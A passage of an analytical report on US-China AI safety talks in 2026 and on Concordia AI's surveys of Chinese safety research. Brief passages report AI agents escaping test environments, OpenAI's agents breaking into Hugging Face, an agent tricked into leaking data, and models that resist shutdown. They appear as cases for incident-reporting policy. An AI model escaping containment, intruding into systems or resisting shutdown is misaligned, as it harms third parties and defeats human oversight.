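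In 2026 the two governments bypassed this problem by having their trade negotiators discuss AI. Vice-premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

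Bessent and He have real authority and already knew each other, advantages that pairing two testing institutes could not have provided. But AI safety now depends partly on tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the people responsible for the AI talks would be on opposite sides of the trade dispute. Neither man can judge whether a model has escaped its test environment, so both still need the specialists that IAPS was trying to identify.

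### What rivals could usefully discuss

Two studies from 2025 chose topics differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries, looking for shared concerns and shared approaches to governance. They read the documents in their original languages and classified them with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents.

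The researchers found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems, involving many groups in governance, and using AI to improve safety. Because they read the Chinese originals, they avoided some of the translation problems that mislead other Western readers. But the drafters of two documents can both write about reliability while worrying about different failures. The overlap is also greatest on fairly ordinary subjects, so a dialogue about them would be easy to start but might do little to address the risk of models that resist shutdown.

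Bucknall and colleagues, whose figures on co-authorship appeared earlier, asked instead what rivals could safely research together. They judged areas of cooperation by four dangers:

1. The work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
2. It could help a rival more than one's own side.
3. It could expose sensitive information.
4. It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by inserting a flaw into shared software.

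"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that the most promising areas are research on verification, which means checking that a country or company is keeping a promise about AI, and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for handling AI safely. Two teams can work on a method for confirming how a data centre uses its chips without showing each other their best models. Joint testing of dangerous abilities is harder, because a good test for biological risk may contain information that would help someone make a weapon.

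The official plans for November 2026 fit these criteria fairly well. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in which Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Comparing procedures is safer than sharing the tests or the results. Yuyuan Tantian listed three possible subjects: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how, and how to give China and other countries a larger role in discussions of AI.

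Neither Bessent nor Yuyuan Tantian included verification among the subjects they named, although Bucknall and colleagues considered it suitable for cooperation between rivals. Without it, the two governments can exchange advice and warnings but would struggle to agree on limits, since neither could tell whether the other was keeping to them.

### The official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said they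 had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Serious official discussion of AI resumed in 2026.

| Meeting in 2026 | What the governments agreed or discussed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
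| Beijing summit, May | A new round of talks on AI safety | Who would lead the talks, and when |
| New York trade talks, September | He and Bessent held the first AI dialogue | What the two sides would do next |
| Washington summit, September | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and to whom |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, according to American accounts | What "minimum" means and how to check compliance |

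American officials announced the incident channel before the leaders met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but official accounts published at about the same time confirmed both the channel and the dialogue. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

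The English texts of the US and Chinese announcements differed slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November as the date.

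Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence." The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its announcement. Someone who read only the American text could think the dialogue excluded today's models. The negotiators presumably knew it did not, so this confusion is more likely to affect the public than the talks.

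Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had discussed AI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

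Bessent's wording, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves the scope of that understanding unclear, because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover an AI system that picks targets for a single drone, while the second might not. If the Chinese government shared his understanding, either version goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons.

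It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a separate session in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the American side may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. But five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but noted it would help only after something had gone wrong. He wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

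The channel was also unfinished when the leaders met. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In October, Yuyuan Tantian had also asked which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't.

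Two incidents from the summer show why it matters which events governments must report. If they must report only harm outside a test, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would qualify, but Kimi K3's evasion of restrictions in a British test environment might not. If they must report every escape, both would qualify, but officials might receive so many alerts that they miss a serious one.

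### Misunderstanding or conflicting interests

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone et al., 2020), an influential paper by researchers in Britain and China, argued that misunderstandings play a larger role in undermining trust between cultures, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. One of its examples was China's social credit system, which many Westerners wrongly believed gave every citizen a single score.

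The paper also argued that countries can cooperate despite real disagreements. They do not need common rules for every use of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical measure for different reasons. American officials might want a shutdown test because they fear human extinction, while Chinese officials might want one because they fear losing control of society. The paper recommended translating key documents, exchanging researchers and studying subjects that both cultures care about.

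The paper covered AI ethics and governance in general and was written two years before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chip exports to China. The conflict between the two governments has since grown, and better translation cannot remove it. The opposing view is that the governments understand each other well enough and disagree because each wants to lead, cannot check the other's promises and has secrets to protect.

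If this second view is right, the two governments would agree only where neither gives up an advantage or has to trust the other much. The events of 2026 follow that pattern closely. Talking and sending warnings require neither government to give up much. The understanding on military decisions could require more, but violations would be hard to detect because foreign observers cannot see whether a person or a program approved an attack. The leaders announced no limit on training, no inspections and no common test that a model must pass before release.

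The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. He was evidently willing to cooperate on some risks but determined to win the wider contest, a position that can be explained without assuming a misunderstanding.

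Trump's opposition to global AI rules is hard to attribute to ignorance of China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. If Trump believed Xi, he opposed the rules despite having less reason to fear that China would reject all of them. More statements like Xi's would hardly have helped if he didn't believe them.

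Direct contact does not always soften people's views. Chhabra spent a day in talks with Chinese officials in Geneva, and the next year he warned the Senate about the resources China was putting into catching up. He is only one example, and the talks may have confirmed his suspicions.

Three summits in seven months are still a weak test of what better understanding could achieve, because the leaders had little time to gain any. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the November meeting lasted an hour. Trump's opening remarks alone covered trade, farm exports, Iran and oil shipments. Neither leader could have learned much about the other country's safety institutions in the time left for AI, especially through interpreters.

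Misunderstanding matters more in the design of the incident channel. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and could not immediately tell whether it was an accident or an American government operation. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation, which both governments want to avoid however fiercely they compete. Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

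The American official who sends the warning needs to know which Chinese agency can reach the power company, and the Chinese official who receives it needs to know whether the sender has authority and good technical advice. Even if both officials know this, a company might hide the escape from its own government, or the government might delay the warning because it would reveal what an unreleased model can do.

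Conflicting interests therefore explain why the governments have agreed on so little, but misunderstanding could still keep those agreements from working in an emergency. In assurance-game terms, a reliable communication channel might also make each side somewhat more willing to believe that the other would hold back.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on who staffs the channel and which incidents to report without either country giving up any advantage. If they don't, poor preparation or low priority would be a more likely reason than rivalry.

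## Landscape reports, translations and directories

Reports can reach Western specialists, few of whom will attend a meeting between Chinese and foreign scientists. Concordia AI published a landscape report of about 160 pages in October 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole Chinese field. Further editions followed in May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Other groups translate individual Chinese documents or compile reading lists.

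### How Concordia AI makes its report

Three Concordia AI staff, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, wrote the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* as 107 slides. It covers technical research, international and domestic governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion.

The report excludes autonomous weapons and the protection of model weights, data and computing facilities, although a Chinese official would call that protection *anquan*, a word that can mean either safety or security. It includes security problems that could cause wide harm, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks, and uses "safety/security" where a Chinese text leaves the meaning open.

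This scope suits Western readers who worry about frontier risk, but it leaves out much of what Chinese regulators do. A hurried reader could overestimate how much attention frontier risk gets in Beijing. To guard against this, the paper states that top leaders were promoting both development and *anquan* "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

They then searched official plans, speeches, standards, company reports, magazines and polls, and found material that few foreigners would have seen. An engineer on a Central Military Commission committee had written, in an article mainly about political and military security, that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence. Gao Wen, who put development first at the Hong Kong forum in 2026, had warned in late 2023 that AGI could lead to human extinction. The warning appeared in newspapers run by the Central Party School and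 the party's publicity department, so he was addressing officials rather than foreigners.

For technical research, Concordia AI followed a fixed procedure:

1. Collect papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially.
2. Keep only those that study frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research.
3. Sort them by subject, such as alignment (making models behave as people intend), robustness against attack, or tests for dangerous abilities.
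4. Record the last two or three authors of each paper, who probably guided the research.
5. List a research group as "key" if at least one of its members holds that position on three or more papers.

The second rule affects the results most. The 2024 edition reports little Chinese research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and acknowledges that this is partly because much of that research uses smaller models, which the rule excludes. A reader who saw only the chart might conclude that Chinese scientists neglect the subject.

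The word "Chinese" is also used broadly. The 11 key groups include Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. Classifying groups by ownership would exclude the first, and by location the second.

Concordia AI judged quality by the senior authors' awards and citations. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one senior author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Both measures reflect earlier work, perhaps on other subjects, and Concordia AI calls them incomplete and lagging.

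Most slide headings state a conclusion, with the evidence underneath, so an official can get the main points in a few minutes. However, some conclusions go further than the evidence. According to the summary, China's signing of the declaration at Bletchley Park, its joint statement with France and its talks with the United States indicate "a growing convergence of views", but governments can sign declarations and hold talks without agreeing on much.

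The authors are more careful elsewhere. They report a claim by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, that nearly 20% of its technical staff for large models work on ethics, but warn that outsiders can't verify it. They also cite a poll in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI's development might lead to loss of control, but note that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear.

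### What the counts show

The counts suggest rapid growth. The figures from the July 2026 edition come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Edition | Papers on frontier safety | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No monthly figure in the summary | At least 13 |
| May 2024 | About 6 a month for seven months, then nearly 15 a month for six | 11 |
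| July 2026 | Around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026 | 28 |

Concordia AI's count fell from 13 groups to 11 after it changed its rules for inclusion, so these first two figures do not form a trend or show that the field shrank. It raised the threshold to three frontier safety papers in about a year, which removed five groups. It also merged two Tsinghua groups because the same professor led the relevant work at both, and added four new groups.

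It is less clear whether the rules changed again after 2024, because EconoTimes reports the newer figures without explaining how Concordia AI obtained them. The rise to 28 groups would be expected under the same rules, since more groups reach three papers when the whole field publishes more, but a lower threshold would also have lengthened the list.

The figures could exaggerate the growth even if Concordia AI kept the same threshold for frontier models, because some of the increase may come from researchers switching to newer models. The 2024 edition counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. By 2026, almost any language model that researchers studied was probably more capable than Llama 2. If Concordia AI raised the threshold, the real growth was probably larger than the figures suggest.

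The latest figures are also for single months, while the 2024 figures are averages over several months. Authors often release papers around conference deadlines, so April 2026 may have been an unusually busy month. The rise from about 15 papers a month to 57 is too large for timing alone to explain, but the increase from 36 to 57 in ten months is less certain.

Frontier safety was a small part of Chinese safety research when the 2024 edition came out. The Emerging Technology Observatory's much broader count of 6,772 Chinese safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averages about 94 a month, over six times Concordia AI's frontier safety count of nearly 15 a month. The gap was probably wider in early 2024, because Chinese output was growing quickly and the broader monthly count would have been above its six-year average by then.

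Concordia AI's figures cover only Chinese work, so they cannot show whether China is ahead of or behind the United States. Applying the same five steps to American papers would allow a comparison. A second team could also recount a few months of Chinese papers without knowing Concordia AI's results. This should be feasible because Concordia AI published its 2024 list of papers and its method.

The counts measure published papers rather than jobs or money. Of the 28 key groups in the 2026 edition, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino, who thinks independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". The available donation data neither confirm nor refute this, because they show that Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023 but not how much of it went to AI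 safety.

The written findings changed between editions too. In 2023 Concordia AI found that Chinese safety tests did not focus on dangerous abilities. Seven months later it described tests for power-seeking and for biological and chemical misuse. A Western laboratory learns more from this change than from the number of papers, because the change shows that Chinese researchers had begun to work on the same problems.

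### Newsletters, translations and reading lists

Landscape reports appear about once a year, so readers need other sources in between. One is Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, which had reached issue 31 by 29 October 2026, when it covered China's new export controls on AI. The newsletter also explains references that a foreigner would miss. For example, it described official warnings in March 2026 about OpenClaw, an AI agent that attackers could trick into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security called its guidance the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", apparently a joke about the software's name, and the phrase got more than a million views on a Chinese social network. A Western engineer who saw only a machine translation of the title would probably not have understood it.

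Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which generates new evidence instead of summarising documents. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it began by covering models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The platform addresses two problems with other assessments. Developers' own assessments are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests, and one-off assessments by outsiders don't show change over time.

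In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and if that version uses different tests, some of the rise may not reflect changes in the models.

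ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, gives readers more of the original text. Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, had published more than 350 issues by 2026. Everyone gets the same content, and readers who can afford it pay to support the work. Readers can vote on what he translates. For *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they chose an announcement inviting companies to register for safety tests, so at least some Western readers want fairly dry material about Chinese safety work.

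ChinAI and Concordia AI's newsletter both covered CAICT's November 2025 report on AI safety. Concordia AI summarised the report's ranking of loss of control in one sentence, alongside news about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. ChinAI devoted an issue to the report's main points and foreign sources. A busy official would probably prefer Concordia AI's summary, while a researcher who wanted to know how CAICT reached its conclusions would need the ChinAI issue.

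Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates whole documents, which suits lawyers and standards engineers who need exact wording. But a full translation takes time and can become outdated, as its translation of the draft generative AI standard did. Stanford's DigiChina project adds analysis, which is most valuable when there is little to translate. For example, the early website of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, did not explain why China had taken so long to name one. DigiChina explained that the lack of a counterpart had at least partly kept China out of important technical discussions.

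Newcomers may not know which of these sources to read first. *China x AI Reference list* grew out of a six-week discussion group in 2023 and arranges readings by theme, with comments on possible errors that its compilers know of. It is long by design, so readers with little time still have to choose what to read. Its last recorded update was in June 2025, so it omits two editions of TC260's framework and all the official AI talks held in 2026.

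### Surveys of Western work for Chinese readers

Chinese institutions produce similar surveys of foreign work. The Fudan University centre that introduced Chinese readers to the *International AI Safety Report* also published *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trends in global AI governance, for the World AI Conference in July 2026. Governance is only part of AI safety, but the project team of 13, including eight research assistants, was large for such a survey. One member, Yuan Luming, had co-written the article on the international report.

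Chinese companies also study their American competitors. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Tencent published a report with a full chapter on aligning large models with human values. The report noted how much OpenAI was spending on controlling AI more capable than people. Baidu's safety team wrote an article on red-teaming that discussed how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological misuse. Companies have a commercial reason to write these texts because they help their engineers learn from foreign practice.

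Concordia AI also works in this direction. It hosted a safety forum at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, where speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan. Sina's Chinese news item *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported that morning that more than 20 experts were discussing risk monitoring, runaway agents and emergency planning.

Universities, companies, think tanks and large media outlets all bring foreign safety work to Chinese readers, who would barely notice if any one of these sources disappeared. English readers depend on fewer, smaller projects. If Concordia AI stopped publishing, they would lose an annual survey, a newsletter and a source of test results.

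### What a survey can and cannot reveal

A landscape report is most useful when the work is public but readers don't know about it. Finding nothing can also be informative, so better surveys can reduce trust as well as increase it. In the earlier game-theory example, an English search that found nothing barely lowered the official's estimate that China was serious, from 0.4 to about 0.37, because it would have missed most of the relevant documents. If a survey that would have found 90% of them also found nothing, the estimate should fall to about 0.23.

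Surveys can show how much information is missing, though they cannot reveal the results of tests that companies keep private. SemiAnalysis did this in its review of Chinese model releases. China Economic Review lists the nine developers it covered, including Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun, so customers and regulators know which companies to ask. Outsiders can also test a model once it is available, as Concordia AI did for DeepSeek, but they usually cannot test a stronger model that a company uses only internally.

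Intentions are even harder to establish. Concordia AI's 2024 edition quotes an essay in which Yin Hejun, China's science minister, endorsed the idea that "development is the greatest security" but also called for equal emphasis on development and governance. Readers can't tell from the essay which he would put first if a safety test delayed an important model, and official statements about restraint may not be backed by action anyway.

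Some people infer too much about cooperation from such surveys. Two governments can understand a danger and work on it separately while each still wants to win the AI race. Yet the introduction to the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, on which Ng and Tse discussed their work, says the Chinese government and AI community know the risks and are working to tackle them, and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible".

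### Objections to the surveys

Concordia AI lists promoting international cooperation among its three main areas of work, so its staff have a reason to look for agreement. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the search for common ground can hide the Communist Party's control over companies and scientists. A survey that leaves out most content control will make China's approach look more like the West's.

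However, Concordia AI's reports contain too much unwelcome news to dismiss as advocacy. The 2024 edition says that Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek appeared to have done little about frontier risks, that companies' internal ethics work was largely opaque, and that industry associations cared more about content and data security. Sceptics can also look up the documents that Concordia AI lists, but it is harder to check whether it overlooked anything that would have weakened its case.

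Readers can partly correct for this by comparing surveys written for different purposes. Remler wrote about many of the same companies but concentrated on threats. He writes that at least seven Chinese developers make systems with "formidable capabilities", and that the party treats these systems as tools of political control and economic dominance. A reader of both reports would learn about Chinese work on preventing loss of control and about the law requiring companies to help the intelligence services.

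Dependence on one Beijing organisation, Concordia AI, is a more serious problem. Concordia has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and holds a senior advisory post on an industry alliance's safety committee. It has also published work with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose research it counts. It operates under Chinese law, so its staff presumably have to be careful when criticising the government.

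Concordia AI disclosed the fees in its 2024 edition, and said that none related to the report and that no government funded it. Concordia AI's position also has advantages, because people who organise forums and advise on policy in Beijing hear things that an analyst in Washington would not. Carnegie's study of CnAISDA and the IAPS search for counterparts showed that outsiders can do good research on China too, but each covered one subject at one point in time.

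Two more recent accounts come from American institutions. Lee wrote about China's safety debate for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation focused on competition with China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's AI industry for the Asia Society. Three of its four contributors had attended the July conference in Shanghai. Both accounts are useful checks on Concordia AI's, but neither is a regular survey of the whole field.

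A second full survey would need money and Chinese-speaking staff. Foreign nonprofits that want to work in China must register an office there or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner, according to EconoTimes. A team abroad could avoid registering or filing by using only public sources. Those would be enough to count papers and compare standards, but the team would struggle to learn what Chinese engineers say in private.

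Concordia AI's direct readership seems to be small. Its newsletter had just over 700 subscribers in May 2024, and *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) puts the number at over 1,000. AI Era has a far larger following on WeChat, but it serves a different purpose. Concordia AI says its subscribers include people at AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and media outlets. These readers could matter more than a much larger casual audience if some of them advise decision-makers.

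Surveys of a fast-moving field also go out of date quickly. In May 2024 Concordia AI reported that China was developing a national AI law, which was on the cabinet's legislative plan, but the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include drafting one. The same report noted that a new standard on generative AI mentioned deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, though the standard set no measures against them. Later in 2024, IAPS found that the first draft of a more authoritative version of the standard did not mention long-term risks. Anyone still relying on the May report would have overestimated how far Chinese law and standards had moved towards frontier safety.

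Concordia AI's remedies are the newsletter, databases of documents and papers that it updates over time, and an interactive website released with the 2026 edition. These help only if its staff have time to maintain them. Although there was a lot to report, Issue 19 of the newsletter came out late, in April 2025, partly because the staff had been busy with the Paris summit where CnAISDA launched.

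### Evidence that people use them

Concordia AI has presented its work to many of the people it wants to reach. After the first edition, it briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute. In October 2024 Ng gave Western safety researchers a talk based on the second edition, but had time to cover only Chinese policy. Maxwell reports that Concordia AI's delegation, which visited OpenAI in October 2026, also met technology companies in New York and Washington on the same trip and appeared at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley.

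The reports did not make meetings unnecessary. American researchers on that trip were still asking how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, three years after the first edition had addressed the question. They may not have read the reports, or they may have wanted a more recent and candid answer than a public document could give.

Some of this knowledge reaches major documents through their contributors rather than their citations. Scott Singer, who co-wrote Carnegie's study of CnAISDA, and Kwan Yee Ng both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They can correct a mistake about China in a draft even if no footnote mentions their earlier work. Because the same few specialists inform several of the main English-language sources, agreement between those sources may not be independent confirmation.

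Evidence that governments use the surveys is weaker. Some participants at the Bletchley Park summit received the first edition, but that doesn't show that they used it. The clearest use in a policy document is in Remler's report, which cited Concordia AI's test results to support a harder line on China. Concordia AI promotes cooperation, but readers may quote its most alarming results more often than its reassuring ones.

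The American government also has its own reasons to want information about Chinese AI. In November 2026 officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly begun investigating that use. For these purposes, officials need to know whether a model is easy to misuse or likely to leak data. Concordia AI's monitoring platform could help them assess the risk of misuse, but the number of safety papers from Chinese universities would not help much with either risk.
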